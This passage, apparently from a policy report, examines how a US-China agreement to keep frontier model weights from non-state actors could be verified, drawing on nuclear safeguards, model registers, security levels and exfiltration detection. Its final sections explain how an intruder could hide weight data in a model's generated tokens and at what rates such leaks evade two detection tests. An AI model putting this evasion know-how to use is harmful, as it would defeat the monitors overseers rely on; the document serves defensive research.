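The text contains no right of inspection. The Council "decides" that states "shall" legislate, but it used weaker language for reporting. It "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months to a committee of its own members. By 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one. The committee's experts record each country's laws in a table, which the committee says is not a tool for measuring compliance. Committee members visit a country only if its government invites them.

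The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also relies on national reports. It originally covered material in international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extended it to material and facilities inside each country. Members must set up a system to protect both, criminalize theft and sabotage, and report their laws to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear material accounts under separate agreements, which are meant to catch governments diverting material, not to test a plant's guards and fences.

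The IAEA offers advisory missions on nuclear security. A government invites a team of foreign specialists, who compare its rules and a few chosen sites with international guidance and write a confidential report. The agency has carried out more than a hundred of these missions since the mid-1990s. The United States in 2013 and China in 2017 each let a team review how it protects nuclear material.

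An AI agreement modelled on Resolution 1540 would be quick to adopt and would bind countries that have no frontier developers yet. But the United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council, so they would help to run the committee that reviewed their own reports. An agreement modelled on the advisory missions would probably improve security, since a visiting specialist may notice problems that staff overlook, such as an unlocked cabinet, but the host would still choose the site and the date. Neither model would let one rival inspect the other against its will. The chemical convention's routine inspections are therefore a better precedent for licensed developers, and there would be few enough of these to visit each one every year.

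### What the United States could show an inspector

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, less than three weeks after Bessent described the protocol. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to measure the hacking abilities of AI models and decide which were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides for each model. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The tests and the draft framework were both due within 60 days.

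A foreign verifier would learn little from this. The government keeps the tests classified, so China could not tell which models were above the threshold. Nobody has to take part, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those laws cover what someone does with a model, and the order does not make it an offence to hold one without permission.

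The framework is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the White House met its deadline on 1 August, it would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the government had still not released it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, but it was unclear which models it covered or whether companies in the framework could share models with foreign governments. If they cannot, the framework could prevent the testing by foreign inspectors that a protocol might require.

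In September, Trump and six AI companies added an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An audit could produce the kind of record an inspector wants, but the inspector would see it only if the company agreed to hand it over.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models but has no power over their release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes it as the government's largest pool of expertise in such testing. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let CAISI evaluate their models, but all its arrangements are voluntary and it does not issue licences. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government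 put the new order into effect, which removed one of the few sources that a foreign government could have read.

California comes closer to imposing a duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, with fines of up to a million dollars for a violation. A Chinese official could read those documents and compare them with what happened in an incident. But companies must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so they don't have to report it when someone quietly copies the weights without causing such harm, which is the case that matters most for the promise.

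The federal government has compulsory powers over exports, and in June it used them against Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order to cut off foreign nationals was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a named company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Outsiders could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The United States had something like compulsory licensing for two models for 18 days, but this did not lead to a general rule.

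The legal basis is stronger for weights than for remote access. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Remote users never receive the weights or the code, so it is doubtful that their access qualifies, according to the Harvard Law Review, though access to the weights themselves probably does. The department could argue that remote access amounts to a release because of the risk of distillation. But the rules already exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

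The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created a standing control on model weights by giving them a category on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which nobody had enforced. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The new regulation mainly covers chips. The general export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which would make it hard to apply them to a model that anyone can download.

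In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because a president can cancel an executive order soon after an inspection, China would have reason to ask for a statute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the American, British and European approaches all relied on computation figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical check.

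### What China could show an inspector

China's government has publicly cited the risk from non-state actors as a reason to control exports of some AI technologies. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including technology for writing malicious code automatically, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. A commerce ministry spokesman said that such technology could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, according to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text on the state news agency's website. This aim closely resembles the one Bessent described in May, although the spokesman was explaining a Chinese law and did not mention a protocol.

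Unlike the American framework, the Chinese draft is public. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three criteria, any one of which is enough to restrict a large model's core technology: at least 10²⁶ operations, at least two trillion weights, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. A foreign inspector could check a model's size fairly easily. The ranking would cause more arguments, since it can change with every foreign release.

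The ministries began collecting information before the list was final. Under the announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers that were already under way. They must register when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. On the form, they state who is sending the technology, who will receive it, where it is going and what it is for. Within a week, DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had completed the procedure, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese news report.

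A verifier could compare the entries in such a register with the recipients' own records, but the ministry has not offered to show it to foreigners. Like any declaration, the register could also be incomplete even if every entry is correct.

Beijing's proposed controls on AI exports have wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not cover remote access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but could get the licence automatically if it installed the model on its own cloud abroad. This makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the weights, since the company still holds them when it uses its own cloud.

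The treatment of open-weight models is harder to reconcile with that aim. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases of restricted technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company files the form. A developer could therefore release its weights to everyone with almost no review, but might face a real review if it gave them to a single foreign company.

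The exemption covers some of China's strongest models. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but falls below the size limit, with 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek has already published the weights, so the new rules would not restrict the model in practice. The same is true of the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which exceed two trillion weights. ERNIE 5.0 is also above that size, but it is closed, so it gets no exemption.

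China has good reasons for this policy. Its developers have won foreign users by publishing their models, and Beijing may judge that those models are not dangerous enough to restrict. But if the promise covered any of those models, an inspector could find that every Chinese company had obeyed Chinese law even though the covered models were in non-state hands.

Export controls also don't cover domestic transfers. A gang in China or the United States would not need an export licence to obtain weights from a company in its own country. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, does require developers of large language models to undergo security assessments and register their services, according to Asia Society. That gives an inspector a named authority and a list of services, but a group that runs a copied model in private has no service to register.

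China also has no single body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and authority over them, according to Asia Society. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its member institutes do. The commerce ministry can run an export licensing system, but more senior bodies can step in when a case touches national security. Foreign inspectors would need to know which body made the final decision.

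If the protocol went ahead, both governments would need a domestic rule that forbids anyone, of any nationality, to hold or pass on a covered model's weights without a licence. The United States would also have to tell China its threshold, at least in confidence. China would have to decide whether a company can publish a model that it could not sell to even one foreign buyer without review.

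## Counting declared models and looking for undeclared ones

Once a government has licensed its developers, it can declare which covered models they hold, and the other side can check the list. The IAEA has done similar work, called safeguards, for nuclear material since the early 1960s. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

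The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of the material in each part of the plant and regularly measures what is there. Inspectors check the measurements against the ledger. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium. It extracts 800 more, ships out 820 and has 77 left. The ledger shows 80, so three kilograms are missing.

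The loss may be innocent, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement has some error. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected error of about 1% for this kind of plant, or roughly eight kilograms here, so three missing kilograms don't prove that anyone took plutonium. But eight kilograms is also the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount that might be enough for a bomb. A government could take that much from a plant this size and the books might still look normal. When the material comes in countable pieces, such as fuel assemblies, the count should match the records exactly, and inspectors investigate any difference.

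Inspectors also try to ensure that nobody touches the material between visits. They close containers with numbered seals that show signs of tampering. Some seals have a loop of optical fibre and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Cameras record movements in the room. A broken seal may be the result of a worker's accident rather than a theft, so inspectors measure the contents again to find out whether anything is missing.

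The IAEA times its visits according to how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, the fuel used in most nuclear power stations. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set goals for how soon it should detect a diversion: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal was longer than the week or so needed to convert plutonium metal. Stolen model weights could be in use the same day, so no schedule of visits would be frequent enough to detect the theft before then.

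### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they choose some at random. Take a store of 200 cans, each with 800 grams of plutonium. A government that wanted eight kilograms would have to empty ten of them. If an inspector checks n cans, the chance that a particular empty can escapes is 1 − n/200. The chance that all ten escape is roughly that number raised to the tenth power. The inspector decides how large a chance of failure to accept and solves for n, which gives the formula in an IAEA technical manual:

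n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Finding a single empty can counts as detection. With 200 cans, ten of them empty, and a β of 5%, n comes to 51.8, so the inspector checks 52. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed, because each empty can outside the sample leaves one fewer unsampled place for the others. An exact calculation gives 51.

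The number of checks needed rises steeply as the number of falsified cans falls. In 2001 the IAEA planned for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted a high chance, and 20% where it accepted a low one.

| Falsified cans out of 200 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | For 90% | For 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 52 | 42 | 5 |
| 2 | 156 | 137 | 22 |
| 1 | 190 | 180 | 40 |

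A government could falsify 100 cans by taking 80 grams from each. The inspector would then need to check only six cans, but with an instrument accurate enough to detect that a can is a tenth short. If only one can is falsified, random sampling saves almost no work. The IAEA can usually accept that, since one can holds only a tenth of a significant quantity.

If the cans were instead 200 servers, each holding a declared copy of a model, an engineer could copy the file from one of them to a portable drive without falsifying any item. An inspector would therefore learn no more from checking all 200 servers than from checking 52. If the engineer broke a seal to reach the server, the inspector would have a reason for suspicion, but the IAEA's remedy of measuring the contents again would only confirm that the file was intact.

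### Registering models by their hashes

Inspectors can still test whether a declared model is what the state says it is. Each government would keep a register of its covered models and give the other side a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string, commonly 64 characters, that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. With a good procedure, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the hash or to make a second file with the same hash. Scher and Thiergart would use this kind of fingerprint to match a tested model with the one in use.

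Handing over the hash commits a state to a particular file without revealing it, so the state cannot later pass off a weaker model to inspectors as the registered one. Each new entry could also include the hash of the previous entry, so that nobody could delete or backdate an entry without breaking the chain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a similar device, a signed ledger of AI companies' code that auditors could examine later.

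The inspector cannot rely on the company's computer to report the hash, because the company could program it to return the registered string whatever file it held. The two sides need a computer that both have examined, in a room that both have secured. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call a group of such machines a trusted cluster and note that these clusters still have to be built. The company would load its file, the computer would display the file's hash, and both sides would then watch staff wipe the computer's memory.

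A matching hash shows that the company has the registered file, but its customers may be using a different model. To test this, inspectors can send requests to the service through ordinary customer accounts and keep the answers. The trusted computer then runs the same requests on the registered file with the same settings. If the service had been using a different model, many of the answers would differ. Some answers can differ even when the model is the same, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much difference to allow, or on settings that remove it.

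Random sampling is useful here because inspectors can detect a server running the wrong model by testing it. Suppose a company declares 10,000 servers and 100 run an unregistered model. Testing 296 servers at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a small group needs only about one server to run a copied model, so one server is the closest thing to a significant quantity. To have the same chance of finding a single unregistered server among 10,000, inspectors would have to test 9,500.

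The drafters would also have to decide which files need an entry. During training, developers save many intermediate versions, and the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. Developers also make compressed versions that run on fewer chips, and train further versions for particular customers. Each version has its own hash. A register that listed only released models would omit many files worth stealing. Listing every version could add hundreds of entries from a single training run, but software could file them automatically, so omitting files is a bigger problem than having a long list.

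A register can also help after a leak. If police find a file whose hash matches an entry, they know which model it is and whose it was, but not which copy it came from, because every copy has the same hash. A thief can avoid a match by changing one weight, which would not noticeably affect the model. A file with no match may therefore be an altered copy, an undeclared model or something harmless, and recognising an altered copy requires statistical comparison.

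### Iraq and the search for what a state leaves out

A register can be correct but incomplete, as Iraq's declarations to the IAEA were. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had secretly worked for years to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. An Iraqi who had defected that year helped them by telling American officials what methods the programme used.

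Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme, which relied on undeclared sites and foreign suppliers. Iraq's agreement with the IAEA had always covered undeclared material, but in practice the agency had concentrated on the sites that governments declared.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places its inspectors already visited. Other changes needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text that each state could choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must report on its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel and its exports of specialised equipment. It must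 also let inspectors into places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth, and laboratories can identify individual particles from the cloth that are about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

Model weights leave no such particles on the walls of a building that held them. The protocol's reporting duties are a better precedent for AI, because they cover the activities a country needs before it can have any bomb material. For a covered model, the equivalent activities include buying chips, hiring researchers and paying for electricity. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits and simple plausibility checks. They would be suspicious, for example, of a major AI company that claimed to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Forged accounts could defeat an audit, but more employees would then know about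 the deception.

Checking that declarations are complete has been slow even for nuclear material. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the European Union noted that the IAEA had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the necessary agreements in force.

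Iran is one of the hardest cases. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not declared the material there. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. Iran later suspended its cooperation, and inspectors have been unable to monitor its programme fully since 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026). Investigators looking for an undeclared AI model would not even have physical material to search for.

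The United States and China do not face this test. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA chooses facilities from a list each government offers, and its conclusion covers only those facilities. An AI protocol that tested whether their registers were complete would require more of both governments than nuclear safeguards do.

### Asking the people who would know

A state can leave a gap in its register by training a model in secret or by omitting a copy of a model it has declared. Secret training usually involves many people, but one person with access to a model's file can make an extra copy. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out people who built or maintained the data centres.

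If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret model, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a group of ten, it would be just under 10%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and governments choose people for secret work partly because they expect them to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could rely on a small, closely watched group. They add that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of their work.

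Better incentives could make employees more likely to report undeclared models. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer has declared, because an engineer needs to know what is on the list to report that a model is missing. They would also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a company could not easily stop someone from reporting.

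Reporting across borders is harder to arrange. An American engineer who told a Chinese inspector about an unlisted model could be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets, and a Chinese engineer who told an American would probably run a greater risk. Each government would have to pass a law protecting such reports, and would be more likely to do so if engineers could disclose only that a model was missing from the register, not how it worked. Even then, an inspector would need other evidence, since an angry employee or an intelligence service could invent the claim.

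Interviews can help when nobody comes forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a plant. At an AI company, inspectors could separately ask ten engineers to name the strongest model they had used that month, then compare the answers with the register. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another on details they did not prepare. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct, but an engineer is unlikely to reveal a state secret with an official in the room. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

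Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared models without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means, and prohibited interference with them. An agency looking for a secret AI project could follow hiring, chip rentals and large payments. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. He also judges that a cluster of fewer than eight H100 chips is effectively undetectable. A thief would need a machine of about that size to run a trillion-weight model.

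Intelligence can also be wrong. Agencies missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, and in 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments used intelligence to claim that Iraq still had weapons programmes, when it no longer did. An agency may be unwilling to show its evidence, so other countries cannot judge the accusation. With AI, an agency that hacks into a developer's network to check for unlisted models is well placed to copy the weights, and the developer's government could not tell the inspection from a theft.

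### Resident examiners and invited guests

An examiner who works at a company every day sees more than one who visits twice a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for AI developers. A resident auditor could notice that staff were using a model missing from the register, or that a team had moved to a building the company hadn't mentioned.

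Two AI companies have started to admit outsiders in this way. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

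These arrangements could produce good evidence for an American regulator, but they would reassure China much less. A company that admits outside reviewers voluntarily can stop doing so, whereas a bank cannot turn away its examiners. The company also helps decide what the reviewers examine, which has mostly been the behaviour and safety of its models rather than whether a list of them is complete. And a company could reasonably treat the existence of an unreleased model as confidential, so the published report might omit the fact that a foreign verifier most wanted.

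A rival state's inspector would need a right of entry under the agreement, and the host would have good reason to fear what the inspector might learn. A Chinese official with the same access as METR's staff could learn where the weights were and which employees could reach them, and, unlike METR's staff, might pass that information to a foreign intelligence service. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it cut off even Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would be very unlikely to give a Chinese inspector an employee's level of access a few months later.

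As a compromise, each government could station its own examiners at its licensed developers and let the other side's inspectors question those examiners during short visits. The inspectors could check hashes in the trusted room without entering the rest of the building. China might still suspect American examiners of protecting an American company, and the United States would doubt Chinese examiners at least as much. Examiners from a third country could help if both sides trusted them. But they would see only the developers the host had licensed, and a government that wanted to keep a model off the register could train it in a military laboratory.

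## Checking that closed weights have not been copied

Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so an auditor checking for leaked weights has to examine what surrounds the file, starting with the people and machines that can access it. Weights are at least easier to guard than technical know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how cannot be isolated as a single digital item.

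### What an auditor can inspect

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 security and AI experts for its main study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They disagreed sharply about how many employees should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The number matters less if staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. An auditor can count the accounts with access, check which of them allow copying, and look for accounts that belong to former employees.

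The auditor also needs a list of every place where the weights are stored, including backups. Lisa Thiergart said in her talk *Security* that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected them to stop. Weights can be stolen from one such laptop even if the main copy is well protected. An auditor should therefore spend at least as long looking for forgotten copies as checking the security of the main one.

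Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder on that machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, like the one Scher and Thiergart would use for testing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. The auditor would also have to check who holds the decryption keys.

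Logs show who opened the weights file and when, provided that the person who opened it could not edit the logs. RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware at its higher security levels. An auditor can also compare them with records that a different team keeps, such as door entries. If the logs show an engineer using the storage room's terminal on a day when the door system has no record of her, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

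Limits on outgoing data are especially useful to a verifier, who can use them to calculate the most data that could have left a site. If hardware restricts a storage site's only connection to one gigabyte a day, at most 365 gigabytes can leave through it in a year. That is too little for a one-terabyte file, although a compressed version might be small enough. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits too. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. The limits suit a storage site better than the servers that answer customers, which may have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

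### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped such measures into five levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Measures an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | All copies on a few monitored systems |
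| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Access through copy-resistant software, with several people approving sensitive requests |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

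Level 3 is the closest match to Bessent's promise because it covers both criminals and terrorists. But they could also get a model from a government that had stolen it. In 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and criminals later used some of them. Keeping a promise that covered this route would require protection against foreign intelligence services, which means Level 4 or 5.

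RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Work has started on a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which cites American rules for rooms that hold classified material and for shielding equipment against eavesdropping on its electromagnetic emissions. China might learn from these rules, but it is unlikely to let Americans assess its companies against them.

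The leading developers mostly publish the security standard they aim for rather than the level they have reached. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required "ASL-3" security to leave a model highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put this standard into effect. Its commitment is very nearly the promise Bessent described, but it covers only the company's own weights.

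Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy keeps the ASL-3 protections and extends them to insider threats, according to the review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry cite RAND's Level 4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some of its older commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. An agreement between governments could require competitors to do so, at least among American and Chinese companies.

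In April 2026 Google DeepMind set a standard of "Security Level 2+" for models that people might misuse. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's Level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. That sounds close to Level 3, but an inspector would need to know which Level 3 measures it leaves out. Thiergart noted that companies do not publicly state the levels they have actually reached. They have some reason not to, since a list of missing protections would help an attacker, but a foreign government cannot put much trust in a level it cannot check.

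### Good security and the absence of theft

A security level is a forecast about which attacks will fail, so an audit of that level doesn't show whether a company's weights have already been copied. A company could pass a Level 3 audit in June even though a contractor copied its weights in May. Another could fail the same audit even though nobody has ever tried to steal its weights. The first company may still deserve the higher security rating.

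Evidence of an actual theft might be a large unexplained transfer, or an attempt to open a decoy file that no employee has reason to touch. RAND recommends decoys from Level 3 upwards, along with frequent searches for signs of intruders. An auditor can check only the period covered by reliable logs, so a company that began keeping them in March can show very little about February.

A lack of alarms is better evidence that nobody has copied the weights if somebody has tested the monitors. At Level 4, RAND wants companies to regularly try to steal their own weights, by hand and with software. If testers made 20 attempts and the monitors caught 19, a year without alarms would be fairly reassuring about the methods they used, but less so about methods they hadn't thought of.

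### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A company can watch most of its network for unusual transfers, but it has to send answers to customers. An intruder who controlled the servers that produce those answers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to limit how much data could leave this way. Two of the five worked at Harvard and Anthropic, and the others were in academia or a research training programme.

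The defence relies on how a language model generates text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Hiding data in the text means sometimes picking a different token. A second, trusted computer with the same weights, prompt and seed can check for this by working out which token the first computer should have picked.

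Honest servers also deviate occasionally because of rounding differences. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. Their checker estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an intruder must choose among the tokens the checker would accept. If it would accept k tokens at some point in the text, the intruder can hide at most log₂ k bits of data there.

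A simplified case shows why this limit is so tight. A free choice among 150,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits. If 98% of tokens allow no choice and the other 2% allow a choice between two, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% as much. The measured limits are looser because tokens in real text do not all fall into these two groups.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. They give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day. Without the check, an attacker could smuggle out the whole model in one day. If hidden data were limited to 0.5% of the output, or five gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days.

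The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which almost certainly means gigabytes, because elsewhere it uses one terabyte a day. If "Gb" had its normal meaning of gigabits, the times would be eight days and 1,600 days. The slowdown is 200-fold either way. But a copy compressed to a quarter of the size could leave in 50 days instead of 200, and if a model were served from several places, the traffic from all of them would have to be added up.

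The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the test wrongly flags, and the difference affects how practical the system would be. The abstract gives a rate of less than 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would produce up to five false flags at the higher figure, while one answer in 20 would produce a false flag at the lower.

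The check takes fairly little computation because the trusted computer can process a finished answer much faster than the original server could generate it, and it needs to examine only a random sample. The system relies on nobody having tampered with the logs or the trusted computer, and on the intruder having no other way to get data out. It would not detect an employee leaving with a drive. Rinberg and colleagues also stress that it detects hidden messages but does not prevent them, so someone has to act on the flags.

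### An alarm that can run indefinitely

An alarm with a 1% chance of going off by mistake each day has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) designed a test for weight exfiltration that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1% however long it runs.

The test starts by separating suspicious deviations from ordinary ones. Rounding can change the chosen token when the two leading candidates are almost tied, but rarely does when one has a clear lead. The test therefore records whether an answer contains a deviation despite a clear lead, using seven definitions of "clear". Counting all answers with a deviation would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one. The researchers first measured how often answers contained a deviation despite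 a clear lead on a server they trusted.

The test then keeps a running score for each definition. The score starts at 1, and after every answer the test multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contained such a deviation and 0 if it did not, and q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The stake, λ, sets how strongly the score reacts, and whoever runs the test must choose it before seeing the answer. If q is 10% and the stake is 5, a deviation multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. On harmless traffic with that 10% rate, the multiplier averages 1 (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1).

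The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games. However long she plays, her chance of reaching 200 dollars is at most 1 in 200. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that their estimates of q are too low.

Experiments on four models used 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the intruder did not know the seed, the test raised an alarm in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised one on harmless traffic. An intruder who knew the seed could stay closer to normal behaviour. The test always caught such an intruder on Qwen3-32B at a rate of 0.026 bits per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's harmless answers varied more.

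Leaking a model at the rate the test missed would still be slow. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, a service sending out a terabyte a day would need nearly three years to leak a one-terabyte model. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that their test does not prevent the theft of small secrets, which would include an encryption key.

They also used the earlier method as a simple alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every harmless sequence and missed the intruder who did not know the seed. This does not overturn the 0.5% limit, which concerns how much data could get past the checker. Rinberg and colleagues had let each company decide when flags should trigger an alarm.

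The 1% guarantee holds only if the server was clean when the researchers measured its normal behaviour, customers keep asking similar questions, and the model, chips and software stay the same. AI companies change their software often, and each change could require a new measurement. A foreign inspector would have to attend these measurements or trust the company's word that the server was clean.

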